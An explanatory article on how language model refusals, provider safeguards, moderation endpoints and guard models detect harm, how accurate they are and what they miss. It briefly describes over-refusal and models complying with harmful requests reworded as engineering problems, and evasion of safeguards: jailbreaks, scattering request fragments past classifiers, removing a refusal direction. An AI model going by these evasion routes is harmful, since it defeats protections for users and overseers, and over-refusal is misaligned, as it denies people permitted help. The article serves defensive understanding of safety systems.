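# Content moderation and refusals in language models and moderation APIs: how they detect harm, how accurate they are, and what they miss

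## What are refusals and moderation endpoints, and where does each act?

Content moderation means checking text, images and other material against a set of rules and restricting whatever breaks them. It began with material that people posted online. Companies that run language models (programs that write text in reply to a prompt) now also apply it to what users type and what the models write back.

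Language model products handle harmful content mainly through refusals and classifiers. In a refusal, the model itself declines all or part of a request, a behavior it learns in training. A classifier is a separate program that scores text for harm. Some classifiers are used only in their owner's products. Others are publicly available as moderation endpoints, which are web services that take text or an image from a developer and return harm scores by category. Chat products commonly combine several of these safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety announcement for one of the company's models, lists refusals from training, classifiers that surround the model, and offline detection as its layers.

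### The path of one message

Suppose a person asks a chat assistant, "My neighbour is away. How do I get into her garage without the key?" The person may be feeding the neighbour's cat or planning a burglary.

The provider's software can check the input before the model writes anything. In Google's Gemini service, a developer whose request fails this check gets an error code instead of an answer. Google's *Safety settings* lists the possible reasons as a safety filter, prohibited content, a blocklist, or a jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get round the filters. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the reply instead of blocking the request. The garage question would probably pass an input check because it contains no threat or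 jailbreak attempt, and honest people often get locked out.

The message then reaches the model, where the question is whether to help. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company aims for its model to discuss violence for factual, historical or preventive purposes, but leave out operational detail that could facilitate harm. In the garage example, the same approach might produce advice to ring the neighbour or call a locksmith, with nothing about forcing the lock. A refusal has the same format as any other reply, so a developer who wants to count refusals has to examine the wording of the replies.

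A further check can run while the model is writing its answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers can stop a Claude model partway through a reply. The developer's application receives the text written so far, a code for the stop, and a category such as "cyber". The application must then remove or rephrase the turn that caused the stop, or clear the conversation, because otherwise later replies will be stopped too.

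Providers differ in what these programs read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's exchange classifiers, which judge a response together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer in agreed code words can look innocent by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models, says that two of the three run with activation classifiers. These are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text and can interrupt an unsafe answer.

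The last layer is a review after the fact, which covers the user's account as much as the message. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material) to flag suspicious activity. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, who may appeal. If staff see an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

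Such review exists because some misuse is invisible in any single message. If the person with the garage question went on to ask how long neighbours usually stay away, which alarms ring silently and where to sell used power tools, each question could still be innocent, but together they would look suspicious. To detect such cases, Anthropic uses a method called hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of account-level misuse. The company gives automated influence operations as an example of activity that may look like a violation only in aggregate.

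The layers also affect one another. OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, so two people can send the same request and get different answers because of what each did before.

OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. This result is for the model layer. The finished product also has classifiers, so the result does not imply that 8.5% of such attacks would succeed against it. The GPT-5.6 card states that its tests of disallowed content run on the model without the surrounding safeguards, to measure the model's underlying behaviour.

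### Refusal, safeguard and endpoint

In everyday talk "the AI blocked it" can refer to any of three different things.

| | Refusal | Provider's safeguard | Moderation endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Behaviour that training gave the model | Classifiers and human review that a company runs around its own model | A web service open to outside developers |
| What it covers | Requests to that model | Prompts, answers and accounts on that company's service | Any text a developer sends, including text that people wrote |
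| The question at issue | Should the model help with this? | Does this exchange, or this account, break the company's rules? | Does this text fall in a listed category? |
| What comes out | An ordinary written reply | A warning, a halted answer, a block or a ban | Scores, which the developer may act on or ignore |

The industry's terms don't keep these categories separate. For example, Anthropic's software reports a classifier's intervention under the code "refusal", even though the model did not decline. A developer who counts those codes is counting the classifier's interventions and missing every refusal the model wrote as ordinary text.

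OpenAI screens ChatGPT with tools that include an internal version of its moderation endpoint, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A detection in ChatGPT usually leads to a warning or a block, sometimes prevents the user from sharing the chat, and in rare cases leads to a ban. An outside developer who calls the public endpoint gets only numbers back.

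In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". A developer can request scores along with a generated answer, but the model still writes the answer. If the answer streams word by word, the scores arrive only after it is complete, when the user may already have read it.

According to the guide, a refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. For example, a model might mention burglary and crowbars while declining to explain how to break into a garage. A flag would indicate that the reply resembles a listed category. That is separate from whether the model should have helped, so the flag does not show that the model behaved badly.

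Google's adjustable filters are a mixed case because Google runs them around its own model, but the developer sets how strict they are. Google leaves them off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers the model's own behaviour sufficient for most uses. Developers cannot turn off or adjust the protections against core harms, such as danger to children. An application built on Gemini may therefore rely mainly on the model's training to handle hate speech or harassment, possibly without its developer knowing.

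### Policy, taxonomy, score and threshold

Every classifier is based on a policy, a written statement of what a service allows. The taxonomy turns the policy into a list of harm categories with definitions. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this list from the guidelines, which specify what is and isn't allowed within each category. Its taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The guidelines can be stricter than the category names suggest. For example, when a person expresses an intention to self-harm, the response must provide links to health resources, so even a warm, entirely supportive reply without them counts as a violation.

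Category definitions also determine how borderline material is classified. OpenAI's endpoint has thirteen categories. Its hate category covers attacks based on attributes such as race, religion, disability or caste, so hateful remarks about chess players, the guide's example, count as harassment instead.

The endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and someone chooses a threshold, the score above which to treat a text as harmful. Suppose a classifier gives the garage question 0.55 for advice on illegal acts (an invented figure). A children's homework site with a threshold of 0.4 flags the message, while a locksmiths' forum with a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. If the sender is feeding the cat, the homework site has produced a false alarm, which is harmless content that a system flags or refuses. If the sender is a burglar, the forum has produced a miss, which is harmful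 content that gets through. No threshold can be right about both senders, because their identical messages get the same score.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says that the company calibrated its scores to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category. If that calibration were perfect, about 55 of every 100 messages that score 0.55 would break the policy. A threshold of 0.4 would flag all 100, including about 45 false alarms, while a threshold of 0.7 would flag none and miss about 55 violations. The better threshold depends on how much each kind of error harms the people who use the service, which the scores don't measure.

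Text can be very likely to count as unsafe without the harm being severe. Google gives the examples "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, though a reader might consider the second more severe. The filters in the Gemini service for developers block on probability alone, while *Safety and content filters* says the default method on Google's cloud platform also uses severity. The setting "medium and above" therefore means different things in the two services.

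### From comment sections to whole conversations

The first widely used service of this type was Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help moderators find toxic remarks in online discussions. Its users included *The New York Times* and Reddit. Researchers later used it to test language models, as Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman explains in an interview with Tech Brew, *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. They gave the models half-sentences designed to provoke abuse and sent the completions to Perspective for scoring. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all used it to evaluate their models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool.

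OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint in August 2022. In *New and improved content moderation tooling*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented it as a free service that checked for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. OpenAI supported its use only on text from its own models. By the September 2024 upgrade, OpenAI had dropped that limit and was offering the endpoint free to all developers, naming social media platforms among its users. The new version could also score images and added categories for instructions on how to commit wrongdoing.

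In December 2023, Inan and colleagues at Meta pointed out that none of the available moderation services distinguished between the risk in a user's message and the risk in a model's reply. In one of their examples, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an unsafe reply that recommends stealing one from a zoo. The services also enforced fixed policies that developers could not change. Meta's alternative was Llama Guard, an early guard model. Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a list of categories, which the developer can change. Many more followed. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper introducing one from the software company ServiceNow, compares it with others from Meta, IBM, Google, OpenAI and the Qwen family.

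From 2025, providers' own safeguards began to examine more of the conversation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) placed one classifier on a model's input and another on its output. Testers beat this design by scattering fragments of a request through a longer text. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues introduced exchange classifiers, which assess the input and output together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates for cases where risk emerges gradually through subtle cues. By July, the GPT-5.6 card described automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across separate conversations.

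Moderation systems have expanded from judging single comments to examining an account's history, but they still look for kinds of harm chosen in advance, and those choices leave gaps. None of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's endpoint covers false statements, misleading comparisons or accusations without evidence. Other lists are broader, and *AprielGuard* includes misinformation among its safety risks, but listing a category does not guarantee that a classifier can recognise examples of it. Vasserman told Tech Brew that accuracy was a much harder problem than toxicity, and that Jigsaw had no model that could recognise accurate information.

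A harm may get past every layer if none of them was designed to detect it. For example, a calm, well-written article could invent a statistic about a common medicine. The request may look like any other writing task, the finished text may score close to zero in every category because it contains no slur, threat or criminal instruction, and one article does not make a pattern of misuse.

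## How does a model learn to refuse, and what happens inside it when it does?

A language model first learns to continue text, and it can continue a request for burglary instructions like any other text. It learns to refuse through further training, in which a company shapes how it replies to people. Companies used to rely mainly on examples of good and bad replies, but some now also teach the model written rules about what an answer may contain. Researchers have looked inside models to see how refusals arise and found that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate.

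### From example refusals to a written policy

The older training method begins with supervised fine-tuning. The company collects requests paired with good replies and trains the model to produce similar replies. Some pairs consist of a harmful request and a polite refusal. People then compare different replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce replies that the reward model rates more highly.

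Suppose the raters see two replies to the question about getting into a neighbour's garage. One explains how to force the lock and the other recommends a locksmith. If the raters consistently prefer the second reply, the model becomes more likely to suggest a locksmith. But the examples don't state the raters' rule, so the model has to learn a pattern from them, and that pattern may depend on superficial features such as alarming words.

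*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, notes that too much weight on harmlessness produces over-refusal, while too much weight on helpfulness leads the model to give unsafe detail. Later variants of the method made the feedback more precise. Some developers replaced part of the human rating with critiques written by a model. With rule-based rewards, OpenAI split a policy into clauses and gave the model feedback on each.

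OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing still amounted to a yes-or-no test of the request. The model had to refuse outright if a prompt asked for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or came too close to asking. Yuan and colleagues consider this appropriate for early models, such as GPT-4 at its 2023 launch, but too blunt for later models that can handle finer distinctions.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a method that teaches a model the policy itself. The paper presents it as the safety training for the company's o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. To make the training examples, researchers attach the relevant policy to a request, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the reasoning and the answer. Another model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers. The researchers then delete the policy from the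 request and train on the bare request, the reasoning that refers to the policy, and the answer. The model learns to recall the rules without being shown them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains in a blog post that a judge model scores new answers against the written policy, so the feedback comes from an AI instead of human raters.

Although OpenAI's o3 reasons about a policy, its refusals still depended on how a user phrased a request. Yuan and colleagues show two requests for the same technical details about remotely igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, and recommended components. It refused the other, which asked more bluntly how to light the material, because it classed the request as help with an incendiary device. A person with bad intentions could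 therefore get the details by phrasing the request as an engineering problem. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to refusal training that emphasises when to refuse and teaches too little about what makes an answer unsafe.

### Safe-completions and their reward

OpenAI introduced its response to this problem, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It builds on deliberative alignment but shifts the main test from the request to the answer. In the supervised stage, the model no longer learns to choose between complying and refusing. It learns to choose one of three response modes:

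- **Direct answer.** The model answers fully when the request is harmless, such as a question about oiling a garage lock.
- **Safe-completion.** The model gives general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts a subject but does not forbid it. A question about how burglars usually get into garages might receive a broad overview.
- **Refusal with redirection.** The model declines politely, gives a short reason and offers alternatives when it cannot safely help even in part.

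One of the paper's training examples shows a refusal with redirection. A user asks about buying gum and walking out of a shop without paying for the earbuds in their bag. In its reasoning, the model identifies this as a request for help with theft. It declines to help, mentions that theft can have serious consequences, and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to fit the new method. The test is now whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or the disclosure of sensitive data. The model may outline commonly known methods of car theft, but no more than that. Intent still matters when the user makes it clear. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a general question that the policy would otherwise allow.

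The larger change is in the reinforcement stage. Reward models read the request and the final reply, and give the reply two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for full compliance with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score *h* can be high for either of two reasons. The reply may do what the user asked, or it may help indirectly, through a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the scores:

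*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose that someone asks how burglars open locked garages and that the reward models give three possible replies these invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| General overview with advice on securing a garage | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Reinforcement learning makes replies with higher rewards more likely, so these scores would push the model toward the overview. The bare refusal earns more than the dangerous answer but only a third as much as the overview. If the question were harmless, a full answer might earn 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a refusal would still earn 0.2, so the same formula also discourages needless refusals.

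Multiplying the scores matters most for the worst replies, because a fully helpful but plainly dangerous reply gets a reward of zero. If OpenAI added the scores instead, that reply would get 1 (1 + 0), nearly as much as the 1.2 (0.2 + 1) for a bare refusal.

The product still allows some trade-off when a violation is minor. If the safety model gave the full instructions 0.7 instead of 0.1, their reward would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, slightly more than the overview earns. Which reply earns more therefore depends on how strictly the safety model scores borderline replies.

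It also depends on what the policy covers. If no rule forbids false statements, an invented statistic lowers the reward only if the helpfulness model detects it.

### What the comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair used a set-up similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and were meant to differ only in their type of safety training. The other pair, the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so any gap between them cannot be attributed to safe-completion training alone.

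The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic. About 67% concerned illicit activity, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% erotic content. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then graded each reply as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, malicious and dual-use. Dual-use prompts seem legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose.

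In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious ones. Among the released models, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 for every type of intent, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

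The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly reflects how replies are scored. A bare refusal scores 1, a reply that offers safety education scores 2, and one that offers a useful alternative scores 3. A model that adds advice to its refusals therefore scores higher even if it gives none of the forbidden help. Adding advice may well be an improvement, since some people who ask dangerous questions are in trouble themselves, but the higher score doesn't mean the model fulfilled more malicious requests.

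Because a model did this grading under OpenAI's own policy, the company also recruited human reviewers. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour without seeing the policy or knowing which model had written each reply. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison.

| Human judgement | Controlled pair: refusal-trained | Controlled pair: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
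| Share of replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Share of comparisons in which the reply was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers found a modest gain in safety and a much larger gain in helpfulness. The safety gain was larger for the worst replies. The share of replies rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower with safe-completion training in the controlled pair, and 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3.

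OpenAI also measured how serious the remaining failures were, using a grader that did not have the content policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were rated moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages describe the severity of failures, not their frequency. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

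In one exception, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity. That would fit the reward formula, which gives a fairly high score to a helpful reply with a small violation, whereas a model that refuses outright can't reveal a harmful detail by mistake.

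### The Model Spec and current models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed safety rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Below these rules, the model should follow developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for a refusal or a safe completion.

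For information with both harmful and legitimate uses, that version tells the model to give neutral facts without detailed steps or calculations. In one of its examples, the model should refuse to calculate the volume of a sphere because the user says they want to build a spherical bomb. The formula is in any school textbook, but helping would imply endorsement. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should usually assume good intentions and help. It should never ask users to explain their intent to decide whether to refuse.

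A user may also ask for forbidden help with an acceptable goal. In one example, someone wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the forgery and offer information on appealing an insurer's decision. Refusing without offering an alternative violates the Spec.

The rules are looser for text that users supply. The model may translate, summarise or classify most such text, even if it would refuse to write it from scratch, because the user already has it. The Spec mentions content moderation as a legitimate reason for this exception. The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors.

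On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announces that the guidance now follows five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Considering consequences suits safe-completion training, which also judges a reply by what it could enable.

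The guidance on refusals has probably not changed much. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in detail in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the red lines unchanged and the documents "philosophically and practically similar". The main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. This is a weakness for refusals because the difficult cases are the dual-use requests.

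The Spec is also a target that OpenAI's models only partly meet. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods. The 2025 version included a similar caveat about the models at the time.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic, for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, also reported favouring replies that comply with policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals to answers that explain and offer alternatives. However, Kwon and colleagues observed that Meta's Llama 3.1, an older open model, often answered harmful requests with only a stock sentence.

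### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Training changes the numbers inside a model, and researchers have tried to find which ones produce a refusal. As a model processes a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. These can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of change across the numbers. If moving the activations along a direction reliably changes one aspect of the model's behaviour, the direction is related to that behaviour.

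Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction for refusal in the internal activations of each chat model they studied. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless instructions, and when they removed it, the models no longer reliably refused harmful ones. Refusal therefore seemed to depend on a simple internal feature, even though it takes a great deal of training to instil.

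*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) later found different directions for different kinds of refusal. The paper studied eleven sets of requests on three small open models. The sets included requests for hateful text, requests for help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests for things the model could not do. The paper compared the directions for each set using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In Google's Gemma 2 model, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

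Yet strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. They refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The style of the refusal varied with the direction, so a model might cite a policy, ask for missing information or gently change the subject.

Joad and colleagues explain this by breaking the activations into smaller features. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others specific to a particular subject or style. The core would explain why a single direction seemed sufficient in 2024, but it does not account for every refusal. When the researchers suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

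Models also seem to have an internal representation of offering an alternative. Kwon and colleagues derived a direction for constructive advice by comparing explained refusals with bare ones for the same harmful requests, then removed the part that overlapped with refusal. By emphasising refusal at the start of a reply and advice later, they got Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to decline harmful requests and still suggest something useful. Their method is applied while the model is running and needs no retraining, whereas OpenAI's safe-completions approach trains models to give similar replies.

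### Recognising harm without refusing

In the chat data that models learn from, harmful requests and refusals nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell whether a direction that predicts refusals represents harmfulness or refusal itself. Researchers often treated such a direction as showing where a model recognises harm, according to Zhao, Huang and colleagues in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

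*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the models have a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Moving the activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Moving them along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without reversing its assessment of whether the instruction is harmful. If the two directions represented the same thing, both changes should have altered that assessment.

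A model can therefore internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found signs of this in languages with less training data, where models' activations often marked a request as harmful even though the models complied. A model can also refuse a request that it represents as harmless, which is one possible source of over-refusal.

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, it may not have recognised the harm, in which case it may need better examples or a clearer policy. Or it may have recognised the harm without this leading to a refusal, in which case more examples of harmful content may not help much. The reply looks the same either way. *HARC* (2026) addresses the weak connection between recognising harm and refusing with a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely together. The paper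 reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

Because of this separation, a safeguard could use a probe that reads activations to detect harm in a request the model is about to answer, if the activations represent that harm. But when Kwon and colleagues tested a detector that compares a request's activations with those of typical harmful and harmless requests, it missed many harmful prompts written to get past a model's defences. Most of these experiments used open models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, whose internal structure may differ.

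## How does a moderation endpoint turn a text into a verdict?

Developers usually cannot read a commercial model's activations, so the moderation tools available to them assess only text and images. Some tools return a single toxicity score, others score each category of harm separately, and guard models generate a written verdict.

### Toxicity scores: Perspective API

Perspective API takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It can also score five narrower attributes: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service is free, covers 18 languages and answers in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues,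 2026).

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers tested it as a classifier in 83 of them, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to measure abuse in online discussions in 50, and to remove toxic text from training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques. Perspective's errors could pass straight into the results of the 140 papers that used it to evaluate models, measure abuse or filter data.

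Perspective scores each text in isolation, which is one source of error. "You're dead when I see you" gets the same score whether it comes from a friend who has just lost a video game or from a stalker. The system also scores only the first 501 characters, so a threat at the end of a long comment doesn't affect the score. Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention this limit.

The training labels don't match the published definition either. By that definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the labellers' instructions let them call a comment toxic for either reason alone. A rude joke that nobody minds could therefore count, as could a polite lecture that makes people leave. The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time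 there.

The score is also easy to misread as the chance that a comment is toxic. Jigsaw normalises its scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even. If the comments are otherwise similar, the same score means odds of 7 to 57, or a chance of about 11%. Researchers commonly treated comments scoring above a cut-off such as 0.7 as toxic, and often didn't report the cut-off.

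Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers or a change log. Some retraining was necessary because slurs and coded language change, but it made older results hard to compare with newer ones. A 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, described by Hartmann and colleagues, used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of half-sentences for testing whether models write abuse. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The rescoring also reordered the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used suite of language model tests, so a model's rank could change even if its output had not.

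Using the same tool at several stages made its errors even harder to notice. If a developer cleans the training data with Perspective and then tests the finished model with it, any kind of abuse that Perspective misses stays in the data and also goes undetected in the model's output.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements after that, but researchers will have a fixed record, because Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than its competitors did about their tools. Perspective's flaws are therefore unusually well documented, but that doesn't show it was worse than the alternatives.

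### Scores by category: OpenAI's moderation model

OpenAI's current moderation model, omni-moderation, is based on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that handles both text and images. It scores text in thirteen categories but images in only six of them.

| Type of harm | Categories | Accepts images? |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | harassment, harassment/threatening | No |
| Hate | hate, hate/threatening | No |
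| Advice on wrongdoing | illicit, illicit/violent | No |
| Self-harm | self-harm, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions | Yes |
| Sexual content | sexual | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | sexual/minors | No |
| Violence | violence, violence/graphic | Yes |

If a developer sends an image without text, the seven text-only categories return a score of 0. A racist cartoon would get 0 for hate because the model doesn't check images for hate, and a developer who didn't know this could assume the cartoon was harmless. The model doesn't accept audio.

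The endpoint's response has four main parts. The first is an overall flag, which is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful. The second gives a true-or-false flag for each category, and the third gives a score for each. The fourth shows whether each score applies to the text, the image or both.

Suppose someone posts this on a neighbourhood forum: "Dave at number 12 stole my bike. I'm going to break his legs. His garage opens with a crowbar if you lean on the left side." A shortened response might look like this, with invented scores:

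```
flagged: true
categories:
  harassment: true
  harassment/threatening: true
  violence: true
  illicit: false
category_scores:
  harassment: 0.88
  harassment/threatening: 0.81
  violence: 0.62
  illicit: 0.34
category_applied_input_types:
  harassment: ["text"]
  harassment/threatening: ["text"]
  violence: ["text"]
  illicit: ["text"]
```

OpenAI suggests starting with the overall flag and then using the categories and scores to decide what to do. The forum's developer might hide any post that scores above 0.7 for threats and alert a moderator at once. The violence score might trigger nothing by itself, since people on the forum also discuss films and the news. OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. For advice on wrongdoing, the developer might choose a threshold of 0.3, because the forum's members live near one another and a burglary tip could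 do damage. The post's score in that category would then be another reason to send it to a human reviewer, even though the model did not flag the category.

None of the scores reflects whether Dave stole the bike.

Developers also have to plan for failures and updates. When a developer requests moderation together with a generated answer, the response can contain an error in place of the scores, and a program that reads a missing score as zero would then let any text through. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that rules built on particular scores may need recalibration. Hartmann and colleagues see a risk of repeating the Perspective problem, because the name "omni-moderation-latest" can point to a different model after an upgrade. In 2024, OpenAI said it expected scores to be much more consistent across future versions. Developers can check this by regularly rescoring a fixed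 set of posts.

### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training as a cycle. The company collects real content and removes identifying details. It uses active learning to choose examples, has experts label them, and adds synthetic examples where the data has gaps.

Active learning means using the current model to decide which examples are worth labelling. Most real traffic is harmless, so experts who labelled a random sample would spend nearly all their time on ordinary messages. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper behind the endpoint, describes using active learning to capture rare events. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), a paper on a family of guard models, Google's researchers used one form of active learning. They grouped similar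 examples, then favoured those in each group that an earlier model had scored closest to 0.5, where it was least sure. They also kept 10% of the examples on which it was confident, in case it was wrong.

If an identity word such as "Latino" often appears in hateful training examples, a classifier may learn to treat the word as a sign of hate. To counter this, OpenAI created synthetic examples from sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling the gap with a group of people produced a hateful example, and filling it with an object such as "black blanket" produced a safe one. Because "black" then appears in a harmless sentence, the model has to learn to consider who or what the insult is about.

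Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier model's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged) across all possible thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The model became better at separating hateful content from the rest, but AUPRC doesn't measure how much of the bias remained. OpenAI claims only that the examples reduced the bias "to some degree". In OpenAI's example, "Latino" appears only in the hateful version, so that pair would not teach the model that a friendly sentence about Latino people is harmless.

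Developers of guard models use related methods. For ShieldGemma, Google replaced identity terms with others of the same kind, such as one nationality with another, and kept the original label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not learn to treat the verb "make" as dangerous.

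### Guard models: a list of categories in the prompt

A guard model receives its list of categories as text each time it runs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the prompt for Llama Guard 4, the latest version of Meta's guard model, which has four parts:

1. A sentence that sets the task of checking for unsafe content in either the user's messages or the assistant's.
2. A list of fourteen categories, numbered S1 to S14, with or without full definitions.
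3. The conversation.
4. An instruction to assess only the last message and to answer in a fixed format.

The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on the second line. If a user openly asks for help with a burglary, the output should be "unsafe" followed by "S2", the code for non-violent crimes. To check a user's message, the developer must leave the assistant's answer out of the prompt. To check the answer, the developer has to include both the message and the answer, so that the model can classify the answer in context.

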